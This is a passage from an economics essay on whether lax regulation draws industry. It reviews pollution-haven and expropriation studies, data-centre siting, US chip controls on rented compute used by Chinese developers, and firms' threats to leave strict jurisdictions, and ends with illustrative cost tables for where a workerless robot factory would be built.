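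Javorcik and Wei found some evidence that strict countries attracted fewer firms, mostly when they accounted for corruption, as they had expected. In those estimates, a firm was about two percentage points less likely to invest in a country that had ratified one more treaty, when the average chance was about 12%. But the result disappeared when they measured strictness by air and water standards or by actual cuts in emissions. They also found no sign that polluting firms preferred lax countries. If anything, firms in cleaner industries were more likely to invest in the region. Javorcik and Wei suggest this was because the region already had too much heavy industry, or because buyers feared having to pay for old pollution.

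Corruption therefore doesn't seem to have been hiding a large pollution haven. However, the sample left out oil, gas and coal companies, and Javorcik and Wei warn that their crude measures of corruption and environmental strictness may have been too noisy for precise estimates.

Candau and Dienesch reached a different conclusion in *Pollution Haven and Corruption Paradise*, which used data on European firms' foreign affiliates in 148 countries between 2007 and 2009. They found that lax rules attracted polluting firms and that corruption helped make the rules lax. A firm may have to bribe officials for permission to open, which discourages it from coming, but it may also be able to bribe them to overlook its pollution. Candau and Dienesch estimate that a 1% rise in corruption increased relocation by 0.28% through this second route.

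They describe the resulting havens as moderately badly governed, "good enough to conduct business" without fear of expropriation but poor enough for firms to pollute. Their examples include China, Morocco and Tunisia. A 1% improvement in a haven's access to the European market also increased relocation there by 0.1%. This result is more convincing than Javorcik and Wei's because the data are more recent and cover far more countries, but it depends on separating two opposite effects of corruption.

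This middle category may matter as much for autonomous industry as permissive but stable jurisdictions do. A country can have strict safety rules for robot factories but inspectors who take bribes. An owner who trusted the government not to seize the factory could be quite comfortable operating there.

### Why so little capital goes to poor countries

In the simplest economic models, large amounts of capital should flow into poor countries. Their workers have few machines, so each extra machine should add a lot to output. The economist Robert Lucas calculated that in 1988 an extra unit of capital should have earned about 58 times as much in India as in the United States, yet investors did not move their money to India. This became known as the Lucas paradox.

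Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych (2008), in *Why doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?*, compared possible explanations using data for 1970 to 2000 and concluded that weak institutions were the most important. They estimated that raising Peru's institutions to Australia's level would quadruple foreign investment in Peru. The working-paper version (Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych, 2005) also uses a simpler method to estimate that raising Turkey's institutions to the United Kingdom's level would increase foreign investment by 60%. Both figures include share purchases as well as investments in plants, so neither measures how many factories would move.

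When the chipmaker Intel was looking for a factory site in 1996, its final choice was between Mexico and Costa Rica. Mexico had more engineers, but Alfaro and colleagues report that Costa Rica's stability and lower corruption decided the matter. Mexico also proposed exceptions to its rules for Intel alone, while Costa Rica made every concession available to other investors. A company that depends on a private exception has reason to worry that the next government might withdraw it. The owner of a robot factory with a negotiated personal exemption from safety rules would have the same reason to worry.

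Other economists doubt that institutions explain the whole paradox. Akhtar (2015), in *Essay on Determinants of Capital Inflows*, argues that such studies consider too few influences and sometimes specify their models badly. He also cites work by Okada in which good institutions were not enough by themselves. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't suggest that investors are indifferent to institutions.

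If factories needed no workers, abundant labour would no longer be a reason to expect high returns in poor countries, and the paradox would partly disappear. Those countries would have to attract investors with something else, such as cheap energy, minerals or lax rules.

### Where investors accept the risk

Some badly governed countries attract plenty of capital. Cust and Harding point out that Iraq, Nigeria, Venezuela and Angola were among the world's 20 largest oil producers in 2012 despite low scores for their institutions. Companies prefer the better-governed side of a border when the geology is the same, but they may accept a great deal of political risk for a very large oil field.

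*Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) reports that primary industries, mostly mining and petroleum, account for around 40% of expropriations in developing countries but only about 22% of output. Yet among 42 developing countries between 1993 and 2006, natural resources made up 35% of foreign direct investment in those that had recently expropriated foreign firms and 16% in the others. The expropriating countries did not depend noticeably more on resources.

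Hajzler's explanation is that governments with bad reputations sell mineral rights cheaply to compensate investors for the risk of expropriation. In the 1990s, Venezuela cut the royalty on many oil contracts to 1% of revenue, and companies including Exxon returned, although the country had nationalised the industry in 1976. Venezuela later seized Exxon's assets again. Bolivia has gone through a similar cycle, expropriating foreign oil companies in 1937, 1969 and 2006. Investors may have understood the risk and judged that a few very profitable years would justify it.

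However, the percentages don't prove that risky countries attract more resource investment. Suppose a country has $100 million of foreign investment, $16 million of it in mines. If bad government drives away $54 million of the rest, mining's share rises from 16% to about 35% even though mining investment hasn't changed. Safe countries may also have a low share because they reserve their minerals for domestic firms, as Hajzler's model predicts.

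A government that can't offer investors secure property rights has to offer them something else, and for autonomous industry that could be freedom from safety rules. Mining companies are the most likely to accept, because they have to go where the ore is. A robot factory isn't tied to a location in this way, so the government would need to offer its owner very cheap power or a very large saving on compliance.

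### What can replace good institutions

Some owners try to depend on the host country as little as possible by building an enclave, a site with its own power, port and security, such as an offshore oil platform. The owner pays for services that a city would normally provide, though a plant without workers wouldn't need housing or schools. Distance from the local population doesn't guarantee safety. In 2021 TotalEnergies suspended a $20 billion gas project in northern Mozambique after insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma. The company lifted the suspension only in late 2025 and put the extra cost at $4.5 billion.

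Guards are even less effective when the property is spread over a large area. Shell paid for extensive security in Nigeria's Niger Delta, but thieves kept tapping its pipelines for decades. The company completed the sale of its onshore Nigerian business in 2025. A compact robot factory would be easier to guard, but it might depend on a power line hundreds of kilometres long.

Governments can also create special economic zones with different rules from the rest of the country. They usually give up some tax revenue to attract investors who might not otherwise come. Shenzhen, one of China's first zones, had the national government's support throughout and became one of the world's great manufacturing centres. Honduras's zones did not have that lasting support. A 2013 law let private investors run them largely under their own regulations, and one zone, Próspera, allowed businesses to choose which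 country's rules to follow. Lax rules were Próspera's main attraction, but they also made it politically vulnerable. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's owners demanded almost $11 billion in compensation.

Próspera's claim relies on an investment treaty, which lets a foreign investor sue a government before an international tribunal instead of in its own courts. A case typically costs millions of dollars and takes years. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips' oil projects in 2007, and a tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019. ConocoPhillips then had to pursue Venezuelan assets abroad to collect. Treaties are probably most useful against governments that care about their reputation with lenders and investors.

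Political-risk insurance pays the owner after expropriation or war. The World Bank's insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, charges an average of around 1% of the insured amount a year. That would be $100 million a year for a $10 billion campus, though insurers may not cover that much in one place. If the yearly chance of total loss is 3%, an insurer that charges 1% will lose money unless its involvement deters the government, as the World Bank's might. Owners can also have trouble collecting on their policies. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept hundreds of foreign-owned airliners that its airlines had leased, and several owners spent years in court before their insurers paid. Airliners are among the most mobile machines, but that didn't help the owners once the government had stopped the planes from leaving.

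State-backed development banks may offer similar protection by investing alongside private firms. *Development finance institutions (DFIs), political conditions, and foreign direct investment (FDI)* (2025) reports that in sub-Saharan Africa their support did most to attract foreign investment to infrastructure, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24). The evidence is slightly stronger for finance (p = 0.085), which has much less equipment to seize.

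A contract can also make seizure less tempting. *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* proposes that companies bid for a project by naming the lowest cap on total revenue they would accept, in today's money. The government then has less to gain from taking over a project that turns out to be extremely profitable. But the owner gives up the chance of a huge profit, which would be a serious drawback for anyone who had moved a robot factory abroad in the hope of very fast growth.

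### Would AI-run plants be more exposed?

An AI-run plant could be easier for a government to take over. Hajzler notes that foreign managers' knowledge is one reason governments have seized factories less often than mines. A government that takes over a car factory may lose the people who know how to run it. If the AI that manages a robot factory runs on computers inside the building, the government gets the manager along with the machines. The government could also use advanced chips and general-purpose robots for many other purposes, including military ones.

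An autonomous plant also lacks the protection that a large workforce provides. When a dispute closes a factory with 5,000 workers, the government has to deal with 5,000 angry families. It would have far less to worry about if the dispute closed a campus like Meta's in Indiana, with about 300 permanent staff. But workers sometimes demand nationalisation themselves, and a plant without workers has no union to demand it.

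Owners could protect themselves from seizure by running the AI from another country or by building in a way to disable the machines remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. The machines were locked remotely, which made them unusable, although their parts could still be sold. Suppose a government would gain $1 billion from seizing a working robot factory but lose $600 million of future investment, leaving it $400 million ahead. If the owner could reduce the factory to $200 million of spare parts, the government would lose $400 million by seizing it.

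Remote disabling is less useful against taxes and bribes. If the government takes half of the plant's profit, an owner who shuts the plant down in protest loses the other half too. The threat of a shutdown might still persuade a government that badly needs the plant's output, but the owner would have to be willing to carry it out. The host may also refuse a factory that someone abroad can switch off.

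Fast growth would reduce owners' exposure to expropriation if it let them recover their money quickly. With a 3% yearly chance of expropriation, a plant that pays for itself in one year has a 3% chance of being seized before then, compared with 26% for one that takes ten years. If robot factories could double their capacity every year, as Binder calculates, a risk premium of three percentage points would hardly affect the decision to build.

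This protection works only if the owner takes the profits out of the country. Someone who starts with $1 billion of robots and uses all their output to build more in the same place would have $32 billion at risk after five years. The yearly chance of expropriation would probably also rise above 3%, because governments have seized mines and oil fields more often when prices were high and there was more to gain. An owner could limit the danger by shipping new robots to other countries, but then the host country would get less of the growth that persuaded it to accept the factory.

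## Do rules decide where data centres and AI developers go today?

Most rules have had little influence on where AI data centres go, but a rule that cuts off chips or delays a power connection can redirect them within months. Data centres show how owners choose sites when little ties them to an existing plant, because they run with few workers and many of the largest are only a year or two old. AI developers have sometimes warned that strict rules would drive them out, but most have stayed and complied. Some have kept products out of Europe for months or longer.

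### Where the largest data centres are

The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the American share of computing power at about three quarters and China's at 15%, though its dataset covered only a small part of the world's AI computers.

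In the United States, the oldest large cluster is in Northern Virginia, where the federal government was laying fibre-optic cable in the 1960s. New projects are also going to other states. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*, an opinion piece on data-centre policy, reports that the Stargate Project, a $500 billion venture that includes OpenAI and Oracle, chose Abilene, Texas, for its first campus. xAI is building a $20 billion site in Mississippi, where Amazon has committed $25 billion. The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle says Texas may overtake Virginia.

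Elsewhere, South-East Asia has been one of the fastest-growing regions for data centres. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). American and Chinese companies went to the region for land, electricity and a foothold in its growing markets (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*).

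The Gulf states offer cheap energy, plenty of capital and governments that can approve projects quickly. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and planned to open 200 megawatts of it in 2026. Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions through Humain, a state-backed company.

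Neither country makes advanced chips, so both have had to accept American conditions. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had already promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to align their security regulations with American ones. A developer who builds in the Gulf may get permission sooner than in Virginia, but the chips are still subject to American oversight.

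### What decides the site

No study cleanly separates the influences on where AI data centres go, so any ranking is a judgement based on individual cases and rough cost estimates. Access to chips probably comes first, because a data centre is useless without them, although this hardly restricts an American company building at home. How soon a site can get power comes second, and how quickly it can get permission to build comes third. Security mostly decides which countries a company considers. Tax can settle the choice between similar sites, and network delay matters least.

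Chip rental prices show why time matters so much. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that a B300, Nvidia's top processor, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,230 a year, or 2% of the rent. If the chip sits idle for a week because the site isn't ready, the owner loses about $1,210 in rent. Free electricity for five years would therefore not make up for a six-week delay.

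Developers therefore care more about how soon they can get power than about its price. In Northern Virginia, the local utility has warned the largest new customers that they may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. xAI placed many of the gas turbines for its Memphis data centres a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state at first let it run them without an air-pollution permit. This looks like a small pollution haven effect, but the lighter rules may not have been the main attraction, because the site also had an old power station.

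Local politics can hold up a project as effectively as a power shortage. In April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had supported a $6 billion data centre. In Brazoria County, Texas, opponents tried to stop a similar project, but the county could only refuse it some tax incentives, because Texas gives counties little power over land use. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* cites such limits on local vetoes as one reason for Texas's success, and quotes Musk praising Mississippi's "insane execution speed". The article argues for lighter regulation, and its examples don't show how many projects each state would have attracted anyway.

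The main security risk to data centres in the Gulf is war, since investors there seldom fear expropriation. In March 2026 drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Companies can copy data to another region before an attack, but they can't quickly replace a damaged campus.

Tax savings can be large because servers cost so much. A 6% sales tax on $30 billion of equipment would come to $1.8 billion. Virginia extended its exemption for data centres to every county in 2010, after Apple took a project to North Carolina. But many states waive this tax, so an exemption gives companies less reason to choose one state over another.

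Network delay is a minor concern for most AI work. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away takes about 50 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice that, and no users are waiting for a response while a model is being trained.

None of this directly shows how owners would respond to an expensive safety rule, because few such rules apply to data centres. The rent calculation suggests that a long delay would matter more than higher running costs. A rule that cost as much as all the electricity would take 2% of the rent, whereas one that kept the chips idle for six months would cost the owner about $31,000 per chip.

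### Rules that attract data centres

Some strict rules bring data centres into a country. By 2024, 172 countries and autonomous regions had rules that restricted sending personal data abroad. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tested whether countries that tightened these rules then gained data centres, in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*.

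Kässi and Lehdonvirta used a commercial property database to count new data centres in 195 countries over 15 years. A language model rated each country's law on data transfers from 0, for no restrictions, to 6, where a regulator must approve every transfer. They then compared countries that had reached at least level 4, the level of the GDPR, with countries that had not yet done so. The table shows the estimated change in the number of data centres opening each year. The true figure probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

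| Countries | Change in openings per year | Standard error | Average before tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.83 | 1.25 | 2.31 |
| Higher GDP | +1.20 | 0.34 | 3.02 |
| Lower GDP | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Larger population | +1.29 | 0.70 | 3.82 |
| Smaller population | +0.10 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Industries closer to consumers | +0.61 | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| Industries further from consumers | +0.58 | 2.06 | 3.45 |

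Across all countries, the result is compatible with anything from about 1.7 fewer openings a year to 3.3 more. The evidence is much stronger for countries with a higher GDP, where openings rose by about 40%, but weaker for countries with larger populations.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta also conclude that tightening had a stronger effect in countries whose industries are closer to consumers, since these industries probably handle more personal data. The effect was stronger relative to the number of data centres these countries had been opening, but the absolute increases in the last two rows are almost the same. The main difference is that the estimate in the last row is far less precise.

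The new data centres do not seem to have been diverted from nearby countries. When one country tightened its law, openings in the rest of its region did not change systematically. This test would miss a shift from a distant hub, such as a European firm moving its data from Virginia to Frankfurt. Cryptocurrency mining sites, which use no personal data, did not respond to the laws. This makes it less likely that the countries were simply building more data centres of every kind.

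Earlier studies had found that firms subject to the GDPR used less computing, which seems to contradict the increase in construction. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two with a model in which a law forces firms to do at least a share ω of their computing at home. If a unit of computing costs p(L) locally and a lower price p(R) in a remote data centre, the average price is

p = p(R) + (p(L) − p(R))·ω

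Suppose a firm buys 100 units of computing abroad at $1 each, and local computing costs $1.20. A law that requires 40% of the work to be done at home raises the average price to $1.08. If the firm responds by cutting its use to 86 units, it does about 34 of them at home, where it previously did none. Total computing falls, but the country still needs a new data centre. If local computing were much more expensive, the fall in total use could outweigh the larger local share. Consistent with this, the study found a larger increase in construction in countries with cheaper electricity.

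A data-transfer law attracts data centres because firms comply with it by processing data locally. In the inequality C(A) − C(B) > D + M, the law raises C(B), the cost of serving the country's customers from somewhere else. A requirement for inspectors in every data centre would raise C(A) instead, and a firm could avoid it by building abroad. The study is therefore not evidence that burdensome safety rules would attract autonomous industry.

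### How Chinese developers used chips abroad

United States export controls on advanced chips moved a large amount of computing. From October 2022 they restricted sales of the chips to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in another country and send the work over the internet. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that even Google and Microsoft were at one stage offering this service, using Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

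The Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Tom's Hardware, renting chips therefore remained legal as long as a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. The United States had also blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models on H20s in South-East Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

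Some Chinese companies may also have acquired chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia needed a licence. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said that such purchases had required a licence since 2023. But the guidance (BIS, 2026) did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop work already under way, and it did not cover renting chips.

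By then, renting computing power abroad had become important to China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it supplies 23% of the country's computing power in 2026 and could supply 32% in 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two thirds of the rented computing is in South-East Asia, so the region provides roughly 15% of China's total. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

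Chinese developers went mainly to permissive but stable jurisdictions. Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that ByteDance also has data centres in Finland, which is not known for lax rules, and that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe shortly before the United States closed the gap that allowed this. The developers needed a country that could legally receive the chips, and its other rules mattered much less.

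The developers could move quickly because they rented space in data centres that other companies were already building abroad, so they had no machines to move. A manufacturer could do something similar if foreign robot factories accepted orders from anyone, just as contract manufacturers make phones for many brands. It would send designs instead of equipment, and the cost of moving, M, would be close to zero. The first manufacturer to need such a factory would still have to wait for someone to build it.

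### The licensing rule of November 2026

The United States extended its controls to rented computing on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world. They need a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. It applies to the combined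 capacity of linked sites, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work across them.

Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must also identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

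Malaysia began to cooperate within days. Its government told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the government advised operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist. This weakens the argument that one willing country is enough. Malaysia was willing to host Chinese developers, but its data centres depended on American chips, so the United States could largely dictate whom they served.

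The operators are now looking for other tenants. Stan quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing capacity, as saying that data centres across Asia were trying to sell US buyers capacity meant for Chinese customers. On the company's index, the rent for a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, after rising from $4.55 an hour a year earlier. Some of this fall may have come before the rule. New orders for B300s still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Smuggling is an expensive way for Chinese buyers to get around the rule, since a server with these chips costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen.

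Chinese developers expect to release models more slowly. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot thinks the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 and may now need until early 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and the rule does not explain all of Z.AI's delay, partly because American developers have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

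Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones, so better design may make up for some of the lost computing power. Chinese chips are a less immediate substitute. Garcia Herrero reports that two of the main Chinese chips perform 55% to 75% below the H100, and their designers must compete with phone and car makers for manufacturing capacity.

Two weeks of evidence is too little to show how well the rule will work, especially since the United States may grant licences. The episode shows that companies will move computing abroad quickly when a rule blocks it at home. But like the Bitcoin miners, they were responding to a ban, not to the cost of operating safely.

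### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and later added offices in Paris, Brussels and Munich.

Altman made the remark while European lawmakers were still negotiating the text, when a company that wanted a lighter law had good reason to sound ready to leave. If OpenAI had carried out the threat, it would have stopped selling to Europeans but would not have moved any data centres, because it trained its models in the United States.

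Other companies really have withheld AI products from the EU, mostly for a limited time.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

Meta went further with some of its Llama models, which developers can download and run themselves. From September 2024 its licence barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

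Regulators have also forced a product out of a country. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data and adding an age check.

Withholding a product is weak evidence of where a company would put a factory, because a company that withholds gives up sales, while one that relocates tries to keep its sales and produce more cheaply elsewhere. The delays do show that large developers will give up a rich market for over a year when they find its rules too costly or too uncertain. None of the delays in the table was mainly about AI safety rules, and the companies had an interest in blaming regulation for products that may not have been ready, such as Apple Intelligence, which initially worked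 only in English.

California is a closer test of whether safety rules drive developers away. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

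No leading developer is known to have left California because of the law. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*, which is critical of state regulation of AI, says that the leading labs were still in the usual technology hubs in the spring of 2026, and expects California to remain the industry's capital. But this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to strict rules, because the law requires little that the largest ones weren't already doing. Moving their offices would also have done little to free them from the law while they still offered their models to Californians. Developers are tied to the state mostly by the people there, and those ties would weaken if AI did more of the research.

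### Driverless cars in California

Uber once moved machines to escape a rule. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco but refused to apply for California's $150 testing permit. Uber argued that it didn't need one because an employee behind the wheel was supervising the car. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded its cars onto a truck bound for Arizona, whose governor had invited the company.

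Uber kept its headquarters in San Francisco and moved only the testing. This needed little more than the cars, some staff and public roads, and the company could bring what it learned back to California. It obtained the Californian permit in March 2017 and resumed testing there on a small scale, while the larger programme continued under Arizona's lax rules. In March 2018 one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe. Arizona's governor suspended the tests less than a year and a half after they had moved there, and Uber closed its Arizona programme two months later.

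Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, responded very differently when California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. The state acted after several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, including in states that had not ordered it to. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

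Waymo could not have served its Californian customers from Arizona, because a taxi ride takes place where the passenger is. The fault was also probably in software that its cars use everywhere, so after another accident in a lax state, it could have lost permission to operate in several others. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had behaved similarly in October 2023, when it stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after California suspended its driverless permits over an accident. It resumed testing in Arizona the following spring, with people at the wheel.

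A company developing robot factories could move its early trials to escape even a rule that would cost little to follow, as Uber did, because a trial needs only a few machines and has no customers to lose. If dangerous failures are most likely while the technology is new, the trials that most need an inspector would also be the easiest to move.

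## Where would a factory that needs no workers be built?

Owners would probably build a factory that needs no workers where they could get power, parts and permits quickly and could trust the government. Few poor countries offer all of these. Many now attract manufacturers with cheap labour, which would be almost worthless to an automated factory. In the inequality C(A) − C(B) > D + M, removing the workers leaves the difference in rules unchanged but changes D, the lax site's other cost disadvantages. D would usually rise for a poor country with weak institutions and hardly change for a permissive but stable one.

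### Wages, unions and skilled workers

Wages differ between countries far more than machine prices do, which is why so many clothing factories are in poor countries. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that almost every country that industrialised after Britain also started with textiles, which still need many workers and only simple machines. Buyers don't care who made their socks, so the article predicts that robot-made socks will take the whole market once they are cheaper. Poor countries might then have little to export except raw materials.

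Unions would also matter less to where a factory is built. In *How Do Energy Prices, and Labor and Environmental Regulations Affect Local Manufacturing*, Kahn and Mansur (2010) compared jobs in 21 manufacturing industries across neighbouring US counties from 1998 to 2006. Neighbouring counties share a labour market and many customers, so it is easier to link differences in their industry to electricity prices or rules. Some states have right-to-work laws, which let employees refuse to join or pay for a union. In primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, losing such a law had the same effect on jobs as a 3.8% rise in the price of electricity. In wood products, it had the same effect as a 118% rise, partly because electricity matters less there. Primary metals already use very little labour relative to capital, so they are a better guide to an automated factory.

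Skilled workers tie firms to a place because each firm can hire from the others. In *What Causes Industry Agglomeration?*, Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr (2010) tested three reasons for clustering proposed by the economist Alfred Marshall: to be near suppliers and customers, to share workers, and to pick up ideas. They measured how often each pair of US manufacturing industries located together and whether the pair traded goods or shared workers or ideas. Industries may start trading because they are already neighbours, so the study also used British data on the same industries to reduce this problem. Ellison and colleagues found that all three reasons mattered, with trade in goods mattering most, followed by shared workers.

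A fully automated factory would still benefit from having a motor supplier nearby, but it wouldn't need a town to provide workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* notes that some of what a mining company buys today is lunch for its staff, so an automated operation would also need fewer local services.

### Power, materials and suppliers

Cheap power already attracts the industries that use the most of it. In two of Kahn and Mansur's estimates, a 10% higher electricity price was associated with 6% to 9% fewer jobs in primary metals, and in another with about a third fewer, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. According to the London School of Economics research blog (LSE 2013), US states with unusually large coal or gas reserves per person also had more energy-intensive industry. Reserves one standard deviation larger raised these industries' value added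 by over 20%.

An early advantage in energy can last for decades. During the Second World War, the US government built pipelines from the oil fields of the Southwest to factories in the Northeast, taking a direct route to save scarce materials. After the war, the pipelines carried gas to customers along the way. Counties that happened to be near the pipelines gained more jobs in energy-intensive industries in the 1940s and still had an advantage in the mid-1980s.

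Strict pollution rules had a surprisingly large effect in the same comparison of counties, reducing jobs in primary metals by as much as a 34% rise in electricity prices would. But the published version, *Do local energy prices and regulation affect the geographic concentration of employment?* (Kahn and Mansur, 2013), describes the evidence on pollution rules as "mixed", though it keeps the findings on power and unions. Both versions count jobs rather than output, so a factory that replaced its workers with robots would look like a closure in the data.

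The need for minerals would not restrict the choice of site much. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's model of an automated economy, so doubling its cost would raise the cost of everything else only slightly. A builder could afford to buy expensive ore from a safe country. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that extracting iron at ten times today's scale would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Copper would need about 3.3 times as much, although aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Nickel production is more concentrated, with roughly 60% of it in Indonesia.

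Suppliers are harder to replace than minerals, but the need to be near them explains only why firms cluster, not where. Kahn and Mansur suggest that lasting differences in input prices and rules help determine where clusters form. Robot factories would at first buy their motors and electronics from existing clusters, which favours the countries that already make them. If the factories later made most of their own parts, owners could build a new cluster elsewhere, and a small advantage in electricity or permits might determine where.

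Automation could also increase political risk in countries that depend on mineral exports. According to The Argument, mines there would need legal permission but hardly any local labour, so whoever controls the government could collect the income without sharing it. That would make a coup more rewarding, and investors would demand a higher return.

### A worked example

The illustrative figures below show the yearly cost of making the same output at three sites, with workers and then without. The plant has 100 of capital, and replacing all its workers with robots adds another 40. Wages are the same at the permissive but stable site as at the strict one.

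| Yearly cost | Strict site | Lax site with weak institutions | Permissive but stable site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Energy and materials | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Required return on capital | 12% | 17% | 13% |
| Compliance | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with workers | 100 | 87 | 98 |
| Total without workers | 79.8 | 83.8 | 78.2 |

If the factory needs workers, the firm chooses the site with weak institutions, mainly for its lower wages. It saves 15 on labour and 3 on compliance, and pays 5 more for capital. An observer who knew only that the site had lax rules might wrongly conclude that the firm had moved to escape them.

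Without workers, the saving on labour disappears and the risk premium applies to 140 of capital instead of 100. The strict site is now cheaper by 4. When energy and materials cost the same at both sites, the firm leaves the strict one only if

compliance cost > capital × difference in required return

Moving to the site with weak institutions would save the firm money only if compliance cost more than 140 × 5%, or 7 a year, which is more than twice the actual cost. The threshold for moving to the permissive but stable site is 1.4, so the firm moves there, although it saves only 1.6 a year, or 2% of its costs.

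The next table changes one assumption at a time in the case without workers.

| Assumption | Strict site | Weak institutions | Permissive but stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 79.8 | 83.8 | **78.2** |
| Robots and computing add only 3.75 of capital | 75.5 | 77.6 | **73.5** |
| Energy and materials cost 10% less at the site with weak institutions | 79.8 | **77.8** | 78.2 |
| Required return at the site with weak institutions falls to 14% | 79.8 | 79.6 | **78.2** |
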